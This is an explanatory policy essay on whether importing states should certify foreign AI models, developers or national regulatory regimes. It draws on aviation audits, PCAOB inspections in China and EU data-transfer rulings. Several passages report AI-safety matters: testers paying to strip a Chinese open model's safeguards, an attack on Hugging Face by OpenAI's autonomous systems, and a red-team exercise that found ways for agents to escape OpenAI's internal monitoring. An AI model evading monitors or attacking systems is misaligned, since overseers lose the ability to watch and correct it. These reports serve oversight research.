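# Certifying individual foreign AI developers or whole national regimes

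## What can be certified: a model, a developer or a state

Certification is a formal decision that something meets a stated standard. Governments rely on it in foreign trade because their own inspectors rarely see how foreign companies build aircraft or make drugs. Officials have to decide from records, which can cover the product, the company that made it, or the government that supervises the company.

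Artificial intelligence now raises the same choice. A state might require developers to show, before they sell a model, that the model will not help users break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and that it will stay under human control. The state's regulator can enforce this requirement on domestic developers by questioning and fining them. A foreign developer may face no such requirement at home but want to sell to the same customers. The state must then decide what evidence to require before admitting that developer to its market.

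The importing state is the state, or group of states acting together, that decides on entry. The home state is the one whose law governs the developer where it builds its models. A weak-regime state is a home state whose rules or enforcement fall short of the importing state's requirements.

Published proposals disagree about what to judge. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, "not firms or AI projects". *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article on the national-security law site Just Security, favours testing each model and letting in those that pass, wherever their developers live. Other industries also differ in what they judge. In forestry, as Trager and colleagues point out, private certifiers audit companies and their projects, while in aviation and shipping UN agencies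 audit states.

### Three objects of certification

A model version is a fixed set of weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, plus any safeguards the developer has added. Certifying a version means testing what that particular model can do or tends to do. China already runs a scheme of this kind, though for a different purpose. According to Just Security, any developer, foreign or domestic, must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it passes the state's content controls before offering it to the public.

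A model's certificate covers only the version that was tested, so the developer's next release needs a new test. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* reports that two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash were the most used models in the week to 22 November 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. Each version would need its own certificate. Even with unchanged weights, a model can behave differently when connected to new software, and if the weights are public, anyone can retrain them. According to a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu refused roughly 95 percent of harmful requests until testers spent an estimated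 $4,400 on weakening its safeguards, after which it refused between 3 and 6 percent.

If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, testers need its permission to do more than an ordinary customer could. They can download published weights and test the model without the developer's cooperation. The US standards agency NIST has made a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, and Just Security takes this as a sign that such reviews are feasible.

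Certifying a developer means checking whether a firm routinely tests models before release, guards its weights against theft and reports accidents. Because the certification is based on the firm's practices, it also covers models the firm has not yet built, which no test of an existing model can do. It is valid only while those practices last, and a new owner or a commercial race could end them within months. The firm has to open its records and let outsiders question its staff, and its home government has to allow the visit. A later section covers how audits and evaluations can verify these practices.

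A decision about a state covers its whole system of oversight. The importing state assesses whether the home state's rules are strict enough and whether its officials enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, already evaluates governments on both questions. A finding can hold for years, until a legislature weakens the law or a regulator loses its budget. The home government must cooperate, while its developers only have to obey domestic law. If the government refuses, its developers cannot secure a favourable finding for it, however open they are.

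A state-level finding is a decision that a home state's rules and enforcement are good enough to admit the firms that state oversees. A developer-level certificate applies to one developer, or one of its models, and remains valid whatever the home state does. The term covers both developers and models because in either case the firm, rather than its government, makes the case for entry.

### Developers A, B and C

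Suppose state S regulates AI strictly and state N regulates it weakly. Developers A and B both work in N. A is careful. It tests its models thoroughly, secures its weights and delays a release when test results are worrying, though N's law doesn't require it to. B does none of this. Developer C works in S and meets S's requirements because it has to. S doesn't know at the outset that A is careful and B is not, and certification is meant to find this out.

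The table shows who gets in under each kind of decision if S and its testers make no mistakes about what they examine. The second row covers a case in which N has tightened its rules and earned a favourable finding, but B has so far escaped N's inspectors.

| What S decides on | A (careful, in N) | B (careless, in N) | C (in S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N's regime, which falls short | Shut out | Shut out | Admitted |
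| N's regime, after reform | Admitted | Admitted until N catches it | Admitted |
| Each developer | Admitted | Shut out | Admitted |
| Each model version | Admitted for versions that pass | Admitted for versions that pass | Admitted for versions that pass |

C appears as admitted under a decision about N because S oversees C directly and needs no finding about a foreign government. In the bottom row, B may produce a model that passes all of S's tests, by luck or by imitation. S would then admit that version even though B still guards its weights badly and would not notice an accident.

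S can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means admitting a developer that does not meet the standard, as when S admits B because N has reformed its laws. False rejection means excluding a developer that does meet it, as when S turns A away because N's laws are weak. S can make either error even if it judges N correctly. In the top row, N's regime does fall short, but A still meets the standard. Admitting B for one good model is not a false acceptance if the standard requires only that the model be safe to use, but it is if the standard also requires the developer to be able to protect the weights from theft.

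How often a decision about a whole state is wrong about individual developers depends on how much those developers differ. Suppose N has ten developers, seven careful and three careless. If S excludes all ten, it makes seven false rejections; if it admits all ten, it makes three false acceptances. Checking each developer with a method that gets one in ten wrong would produce one error on average, which could be of either kind. If all ten were careless, excluding them all would produce no errors and avoid ten investigations.

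These errors are not equally serious, though. After a false rejection, A loses its sales and customers in S lose access to a good product. A false acceptance lets in a model that may harm people, and if the harm is a successful attack on a hospital network, one such error could outweigh all seven false rejections. S must also decide what to assume about a developer that nobody has checked. Later sections discuss this default presumption.

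### What access means for AI

Market access means permission to sell or offer an AI model or service to users in a given state, S. A model can reach those users in several ways, and S has much more control over some than others.

S has the most control over a hosted service, where the developer keeps the weights on its own computers or a cloud company's and customers send requests over the internet. S can forbid the sale, and a developer that wants to be paid by companies in S has reason to comply. In one case, a developer's own government cut off access to a hosted model. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds. Sometimes the host is a local company that regulators in S already supervise. Nolan also notes reports that Moonshot was negotiating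 with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to have them host Kimi K3 for a share of the revenue.

A foreign model can also be built into another company's product, and customers may not know that a foreign developer is involved. The legal software company Harvey built its Tenet model by further training Kimi K3, and Thomson Reuters built its document-review model on a system it had adapted from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open model family. Both companies disclosed this. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. According to the House report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, this became public only after an independent developer identified it.

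Trager and colleagues propose that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. Enforcing the ban would require something like the tracking used for timber, where auditors follow certified wood from owner to owner because it looks the same as uncertified wood. Trager and colleagues note that digital goods can be just as hard to tell apart, though techniques exist for marking them.

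### Weights without a customs check

A developer may also publish a model's weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and use it as they like, including for cyberattacks. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating one, so many more people can do it. Nothing physical crosses the border, and often no payment does either. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese open models, but according to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, neither had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

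Refusing market access does little once a model's weights are public. If S correctly rejects B and B then posts its weights on a public website, B can't sell its service in S, but a startup there can still download the weights, retrain them and sell the result under another name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), writing jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made much the same complaint about Chinese models, which can pass from product to product without anyone disclosing where they came from. The trade magazine Open Source For You reported in July 2026 that US officials have acknowledged they cannot realistically remove or block models that companies have already downloaded and run themselves.

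Much of the evidence on how widely foreign weights spread concerns China, whose developers publish many of the most popular ones. This evidence does not show whether those developers resemble A or B. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. Models adapted from Chinese originals made up 70 percent of new adaptations in February 2026, up from 10 percent in November 2023. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of all downloads from its site over the past year at 41 percent. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reported that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the site by March.

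Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test that downloads the same small model every night is counted every time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it is counted once. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find the same trend in other data. Traffic on OpenRouter is a closer measure of use. According to Yicai Global, six of the nine most used models there in the week to 22 November 2026 were Chinese. Those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model had made the top nine. These figures leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer or runs a model privately.

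Spending data suggest a much smaller shift. Nolan reports that 6.1 percent of the businesses that buy AI among customers of Ramp, a corporate spending company, paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. But businesses that run free weights on their own machines don't pay these platforms, and a refusal of access would miss them too. Nobody has a reliable count of such businesses.

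S keeps some influence over companies within its borders. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Companies willing to follow such rules can usually do so with tolerable disruption. DoorDash, which had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. These rules don't stop someone who ignores the law. When an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek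 model, it made no difference whether DeepSeek had permission to sell there.

Open weights also make it unclear whom S is judging. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, asks how a ban on Chinese open models would treat one that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Similarly, if a startup in S retrains A's published weights, the result is a new model version from a new developer whose home state is S. A certificate for A's original model does not describe the new version, and a finding about N does not cover the startup that now sells it.

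## Certifying a state: what a finding about a regime covers

In 2023, Trager and colleagues published the fullest plan for certifying how states regulate AI. The International AI Organization they proposed would work out minimum safety standards with national regulators, then certify every state that had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Developers would answer to their own national regulator, much as airlines do.

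One sketch of the rules a state might have to adopt centres on three licences. A developer would need a licence to train large models, and to get it would have to show that its computer systems were secure. It would need another licence for each large model, and would have to tell the regulator in advance what data and hardware it planned to use. Large data centres would also need a licence, and their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

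The ban on imports made with AI from uncertified states would give the certificates their force. If state N failed certification, its careful developer A and its careless developer B would both lose their customers in member states. A carmaker in a third country might also lose sales if it had used A's model to design its cars. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips to N. A later section covers whether trade law permits such bans.

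In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, co-author Harack (2024) described a basic and a strong form of enforcement. In the basic form, each member decides for itself whether to impose the ban. A ban deprives a member's own companies of a supplier, so each member would rather leave it to the others. In the strong form, a state must write the ban into its own law before it can be certified. The ban then stays in force by default, and a member that wants to spare N has to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that the strong form would take more political will to launch. If a large market left, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink back to the basic form or collapse.

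### Why the home state would do the inspecting

The case for certifying states rather than developers starts from the need to protect trade secrets. To judge whether an advanced model is safe, an inspector may need to see its internal workings and how the developer trained it. Inspectors could leak this information, and spies could copy it from the inspectorate's files. States with leading developers would therefore resist an international inspectorate, especially one with staff from rival states. Trager and colleagues cite the belief that some governments learned nuclear secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A domestic regulator can see the same material without taking it abroad. Trager and colleagues would therefore have the regulator inspect the developer and the international body inspect the regulator. The regulator would then act as a "firewall" between the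 developer and the international body.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this protection, because writing a standard can require secret knowledge. Suppose the licensing rules apply to any model trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. If a developer finds a way to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, the threshold becomes too high, but the people who set it won't know unless someone tells them. They suggest copying the IAEA's rules for handling intelligence, under which a government can brief the director and a few trusted staff. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, though other states might then be slower to adopt it.

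A second argument is that N's regulator can punish B directly, by fining it or withdrawing its licence, while an international body would have to ask governments to act. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, a route that Trager and colleagues consider too politicised and slow for AI.

Many states could not staff a regulator capable of inspecting an AI developer, so the organization would offer to do inspections for them. Its staff would examine a developer at the home state's request, and the home state would impose any penalty. This would cost a small state less than building its own agency, and buyers abroad might trust the results more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's work to elevator inspection, where people have more faith in an outside inspector's notice than in one signed by the building's owner.

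International staff would therefore examine some individual developers, and the plan also allows states to do so. A leading state could run its own programme for certifying foreign developers, and members could in some cases make firm-level monitoring a condition of market entry. Trager and colleagues expect such checks to be controversial because they apply one state's law inside another. They also warn that the checks could make state certificates less attractive. If A could enter S's market by submitting to S's inspectors, it would have less reason to press N for better laws.

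### Aviation oversight

The plan borrows most from aviation, where a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits states. Its auditors put a standard list of questions to each government, covering eight areas that run from legislation to accident investigation. The law firm Deneys explains how ICAO turns the answers into a score for "effective implementation":

score = (questions the state satisfactorily implements ÷ questions that apply to it) × 100

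An ICAO working paper covering the period to the end of 2024 gives a global average of 67.71 percent. The trade site Aviación al Día gives 69.8 percent for 2025. The journalist Omobola gives 70.4 percent in a report on a 2026 ICAO mission that raised Nigeria's score from 70.23 to 91.45 percent.

ICAO can also declare a "significant safety concern" about a state's oversight, and nine remained open at the end of 2024. According to a note on ICAO's *USOAP Results* page, such a concern does not necessarily indicate a fault in the state's airlines or aircraft.

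ICAO publishes these results but leaves enforcement to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses any country whose airlines fly to the United States, apply to do so, or carry passengers under a US airline's flight code. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* page states that the programme assesses whether a country can meet ICAO standards, not whether its airlines can. Assessors check, among other things, whether the country has the necessary laws, trains its inspectors, monitors airlines and resolves the safety problems it finds.

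The country receives one of two ratings. Category 1 means that its regulator licenses and oversees airlines to ICAO standards. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country can be rated Category 2 if its regulator lacks legal powers, expertise, trained staff, guidance for inspectors or adequate records. Its airlines that already fly to the United States may then continue at their current level under closer FAA surveillance, but cannot add services. If the country has no existing service, its airlines cannot start one. Either group can still add flights by hiring an aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline in a Category 1 country. Those flights then come under another state's oversight.

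The ratings list in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) has 84 entries. Only four were in Category 2 in April 2025: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the shared regulator of six Eastern Caribbean states. The first assessments in the 1990s had found deficiencies in two-thirds of regulators. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA treats this improvement as broad evidence that the programme works. It probably is some evidence, but the FAA removes countries that stop flying to the United States and dealing with the agency, so the list leaves out some of the states with the least reason to improve.

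The same statement cut the time an inactive country stays on the list from four years to two. The FAA had found its ratings unreliable after two years without regular dealings with the foreign regulator. ICAO has a similar problem. Its *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 20 audit activities in 2025. Even if each covered a different state, visiting all 193 members at that pace would take almost ten years. ICAO's new deputy director for monitoring sees a need to explore time limits on old results. An AI regime could go out of date sooner, since a regulator that understood last year's models may not know how to test this year's.

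The FAA checks individual airlines as well as rating countries. Each foreign airline that flies its own aircraft to the United States needs operating specifications from the FAA, and a good country rating only lets it apply. The FAA also inspects foreign aircraft when they land. An AI organization that certified states and never looked at developers would rely more on state certification than the aviation system it copies does.

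### Mexico's downgrade

A poor FAA rating of a country's aviation regulator restricts that country's airlines, as happened with Mexico. The FAA reassessed Mexico's regulator between October 2020 and February 2021, found several failures to meet ICAO standards, and moved the country to Category 2 in May 2021. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add any, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes.

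The rating did not distinguish between Mexican airlines. Delta, which owned 49 percent of Aeromexico and sold seats on its flights, also lost business. Travel Weekly's *FAA downgrades Mexico civil aviation authority's safety rating* reported that Delta's president called Aeromexico "incredibly safe" and blamed the regulator's procedures. If he was right, Aeromexico was in developer A's position. Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, said the country had met its obligations and US airlines stood to gain from the decision.

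US airlines gained as Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32 percent to about 27 percent by the first half of 2023, according to Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). The downgrade may not account for the whole drop, since air travel was also recovering from the pandemic, but Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, called the downgrade a major blow to Mexican carriers.

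Mexico overhauled its aviation law, and the FAA repeatedly sent experts to help its regulator. The FAA returned Mexico to Category 1 in September 2023, 28 months after the downgrade (*Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). A 2010 downgrade had lasted only four months. A careful AI developer shut out for as long as 28 months would miss several generations of models.

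The FAA was auditing Mexico again in autumn 2026 and found 21 gaps, which must be closed by December, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). Mexico keeps Category 1 in the meantime, and El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) says a final decision is expected in February 2027. Na'a's *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* (2026) reports that the government has promised its regulator a larger budget and 100 more staff. CAPA's *Mexican carriers continue to face uncertainty on transborder routes* reported in November that the airlines were publicly confident of avoiding a downgrade.

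Mexico's response is what supporters of state-level findings hope for. The threat to its airlines got the government to spend money on oversight, which no certificate for Aeromexico alone would have done. But the airlines suffered for the regulator's failings while they waited, and they could not hire its inspectors or rewrite its procedures themselves.

### Access: American audit inspectors in China

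Trager and colleagues' arguments about secrets and capacity suggest that certifying states is convenient. A stronger claim is that some facts about a developer depend on its government, so the developer cannot vouch for them. For example, the government decides whether foreign inspectors may visit, an issue the United States and China argued over for more than a decade.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the US regulator that inspects the accounting firms of companies listed on American exchanges. Congress created it in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and gave it authority over foreign accounting firms too. Dozens of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong registered with it, including members of global networks such as KPMG and PwC. The Chinese authorities, citing sovereignty and state secrets, refused to give the PCAOB full access to the firms' work. Under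 a securities law in force since March 2020, nobody in China may send documents about securities business out of the country without official approval, so a firm that opened its files to the PCAOB without that approval would have broken Chinese law.

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented roughly $300 million of sales. That December the United States enacted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bars trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position keeps the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut that period to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect firms based in mainland China or Hong Kong. The finding covered every registered firm in both places because they all faced the same obstacle.

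More than a hundred Chinese companies then faced removal from American exchanges. In August 2022 China signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview staff. The PCAOB sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks to find out whether China would keep to the terms, and withdrew its finding in December.

The inspectors reviewed four audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the PwC audits. China's permission allowed inspectors to examine the firms, but it was not evidence that the firms' work was good.

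The agreement was still in force in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai. According to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026), Washington is stepping up its scrutiny of the arrangement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), also on the visit, reports that the American side will not lower its standards in China and regards continued full access as the key to cooperation. China can withdraw that access whenever it decides that the listings no longer justify it.

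The dispute supports a narrower claim than the one behind the International AI Organization. The United States asked the Chinese government for permission, which only the state could give, and then used its own inspectors to examine individual firms. It never certified China's own audit regulator as good enough.

### Non-interference: the Schrems II ruling

A government can also make a firm break a promise the firm meant to keep. European courts have dealt with this problem in data protection law, which gives companies two main routes for sending personal data abroad. The European Commission can find that another country protects personal data adequately, which amounts to a state-level finding. Alternatively, the sender and the foreign recipient can sign standard contract terms, in which the recipient makes its own promises about the data.

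Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. In July 2020, in the case known as Schrems II, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's favourable finding about the United States, because American law let the agencies collect more data than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge them in court.

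The Court left the standard contract terms in place but noted that a contract does not bind a government that has not signed it. Senders must therefore check whether the law in the recipient's country would let the authorities override the recipient's promises. If it would, they must find some other protection or stop sending the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, later said that encryption can provide this protection if the key stays in Europe. But the board could think of no technical measure that would keep an intelligence agency out when the recipient has to read the data to do its job.

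In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance and set up a review court for complaints from abroad. In July 2023 the Commission issued a new favourable finding, which covers American companies that join a scheme run by the Commerce Department. In May 2023, before that finding, the Irish regulator had fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to send data to the United States under the standard terms. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, chiefly because the company's staff in China could open European data remotely and the company had not shown that this data was as well protected as in the EU.

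The new finding about the United States has also faced difficulties. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees parts of the arrangement, leaving the board without a quorum. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the finding. The court dismissed his case in September 2025, and his appeal was still pending at the start of 2026. Much of the protection depends on Biden's executive order, which a later president can revoke without Congress's approval.

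### Orders to an AI developer

Suppose S inspects A, finds its models safe and its weights well guarded, and gives it a developer-level certificate. N's government could then forbid A to admit S's auditors again, or order A to hand over a copy of its weights and tell nobody. Either order would undermine the certificate, even though it was correct when S issued it and A has been no less careful since.

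S would notice the first order at once because its auditors would be shut out. It could let the certificate lapse, and the damage would be limited to whatever had happened since the last visit. The second order is worse for S because A's records would look the same as before. N's intelligence service would have a copy of the model and could remove its safeguards, while S still relied on a certificate that the weights were secure.

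A could try to keep its weights out of N's reach by storing them on computers in S. This would help if A's staff in N could not copy them, but people who train and repair a model usually need access to it. The data protection board's difficulty applies here too, because a developer cannot easily keep N out of something its own engineers in N have to work on.

S therefore has good reason to examine N's law and practice, however well A does in an audit. How strictly N regulates AI has little to do with what S needs to know, because a state can have both an excellent AI regulator and an intelligence service with sweeping powers. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The EU's highest court has twice struck down a favourable finding about the United States because of American surveillance law, in Schrems II and in an earlier case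 that Schrems brought. The United States also interfered openly with a developer's service in 2026, when it briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. A single grade for "AI oversight" could hide all of this, so S would do better to make separate findings on access, interference and the quality of N's regulation.

Even a finding on interference would give S limited assurance. The Court of Justice could study American surveillance because the United States publishes its statutes and Edward Snowden had leaked documents about the programmes. S may have much less evidence about a state with secret rules and obedient courts. Only N's government can guarantee that it won't interfere, but it could promise this and then interfere secretly, so S has to judge whether to believe it.

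### Different firms under the same regime

The most serious objection to state-level findings is that even a correct finding about N does not distinguish A from B. The objection is stronger when N has passed good laws but does not enforce them, because B then has no reason to change, while N's laws look reassuring to S.

ICAO's results suggest that weak enforcement is common. In its figures to the end of 2024, states scored lowest on resolving the safety problems they had found, at 57.14 percent, followed by surveillance of airlines at 63.07 percent and qualified technical staff at 63.21 percent. Writing the law was not among the three weakest elements, so many governments evidently find it easier to pass an aviation act than to keep enough inspectors or make airlines fix faults.

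These figures also support the usual reply, since ICAO could publish them only because its auditors look beyond the statutes. Trager and colleagues take the Financial Action Task Force as a model and would have the AI organization do something similar. The Task Force assesses 11 outcomes, such as whether a state's measures against money laundering work in practice. ICAO is also putting more effort into this. In 2026 it trained more than 110 auditors to assess how states oversee airlines' internal safety systems, and to distinguish processes that people use from those that exist only on paper.

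An effectiveness test would catch a regulator that never visits B, but it is harder to design for AI than for aviation because there is much less evidence to judge by. An aviation assessor can read decades of accident reports and inspection files. Few AI regulators have punished a developer for unsafe practices, and the worst accidents the rules are meant to prevent may never have happened. Even in finance, Trager and colleagues admit, trends in money laundering are hard to measure. Their figure for the Task Force's success, a rise in compliant countries from 36 to 76 percent between 2012 and 2022, measures compliance with its recommendations, not the reduction in money laundering.

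The test also conflicts with the firewall. To find out whether N's regulator does its job, an assessor would want to pick some developers, read the regulator's files on them and perhaps repeat a few of its tests. Those files contain the secrets the regulator is supposed to keep from international staff. The assessor could instead read edited files or interview N's inspectors, but N would then control much of the evidence about itself. Trager and colleagues discuss how to protect secrets when writing standards, but they do not resolve this problem for assessing regulators. The assessment is likely to be weakest for the regimes that matter most, because states with leading developers have the most secrets to protect.

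The effectiveness test does not remove the differences between firms, either. S can use it to estimate how often a firm like B escapes, which helps S decide whether to trust the regime, but S still won't know which firm is B.

### Twenty AI regimes compared

An organization certifying states today would find that their laws differ widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. None of the twenty hosts a developer at the technical frontier. France and Canada come closest, with Mistral and Cohere, but neither company appears to have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law.

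The researchers read the legal texts and recorded individual provisions in four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty regimes have provisions in at least three areas, and eleven have provisions in all four, but only five have more than one provision in every area.

Their legal force varies much more. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies and proposals. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Several governments have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of them can act on their findings.

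Most of the binding duties fall on companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, because existing regulators already supervised them. Prohibitions concern uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities. A regulator under such rules may be good at punishing a bank that misuses a model but have no power over the company that built it. S would therefore learn little about A or B from the regulator's record.

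The mapping is limited as evidence about certification because it leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and covers what the rules say but not whether officials enforce them. Its twenty jurisdictions are more likely to be importing states than home states, but under the strong form of the International AI Organization, importing states need certificates too. Nineteen of the 20 would currently fail a standard that included a binding duty to evaluate models. If the organization dropped that duty so that they could join, its certificate would no longer show that anyone had to test a model before release.

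Some of these states may close the gap. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties for developers that are among the most demanding in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are moving ahead of several richer countries. Inspectors on loan from the organization would help a state that lacked experts, but the state would still need a law that let it punish a developer for what they found.

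## Certifying a developer: practices, audits and model evaluations

A certificate for an individual developer is useful only if it rests on evidence that is harder for the careless developer B to fake than for the careful developer A to supply. State S can ask for a developer's own documents, send auditors into the company, or test the finished model.

| Evidence | Access S needs | How long the result holds | How B could pass |
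|---|---|---|---|
| Documented practices | Policies and internal records, which B can send from abroad | Until B changes its policy or stops following it | Copy A's policy and send flattering records |
| Audit with inside access | Staff, internal models, records and computer systems, with N's permission | Until the staff, the systems or the commercial pressures change | Pick a lenient auditor or narrow the scope |
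| Model evaluation | The model, through the developer's service or as downloaded weights | Until the model or its safeguards change | Train the model for the tests, or benefit from its behaving better under test |

### Documented practices

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for, the thresholds at which an ability becomes worrying, and the safeguards they will add at each threshold. To check whether a developer follows its framework, S would need dated records, such as test results from before each release and the resulting decisions. B could write a framework as good as A's within weeks, but it would have more trouble inventing two years of consistent records, especially if S punished false statements.

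Even honest records leave S dependent on the developer's judgement, because the developer usually decides whether its own model has reached a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compared Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have had no independent assessment to compare with Anthropic's.

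Outsiders can also review a developer's methods without repeating its tests. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had done this. OpenAI read the review before publication and had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft. The removal did not alter METR's conclusions. A review like this is cheaper than an audit, but the reviewer has to trust the results it is given.

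### Audits with inside access

Auditors inside a company can examine things that never reach customers. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that some of the worst accidents could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. It also cites an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems in 2026, in which the problem arose so early in development that testing the final model could not have caught it.

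An exercise at OpenAI that year shows what such access can uncover. Two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. S could have missed this gap if it had tested only the released models. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

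An audit can also cover a company over time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers supplied their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than timed to model releases. A developer's certificate would need a similar schedule, since a finding about monitoring in March is weak evidence about a system the company rebuilds in June.

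Auditors still depend on the people they audit for information. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which came through the company. An auditor can compare these sources and notice contradictions. But if B's managers agreed on a false account and hid any files that showed otherwise, a short visit might not expose the deception.

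In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how well they would withstand such deception. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the outside testing that developers already allow. The highest levels involve continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to mislead the auditor, and level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

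The levels would let S tell from a certificate how much checking lay behind it. They would also show how demanding foreign certification is. S might accept level 1 from a domestic developer, which it can fine or raid if the audit is wrong. It has fewer remedies against a developer in N, so it has reason to ask for a higher level there, even though access is hardest to get.

### What outside assessors could see and publish in late 2026

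In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun work and that the company also used SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

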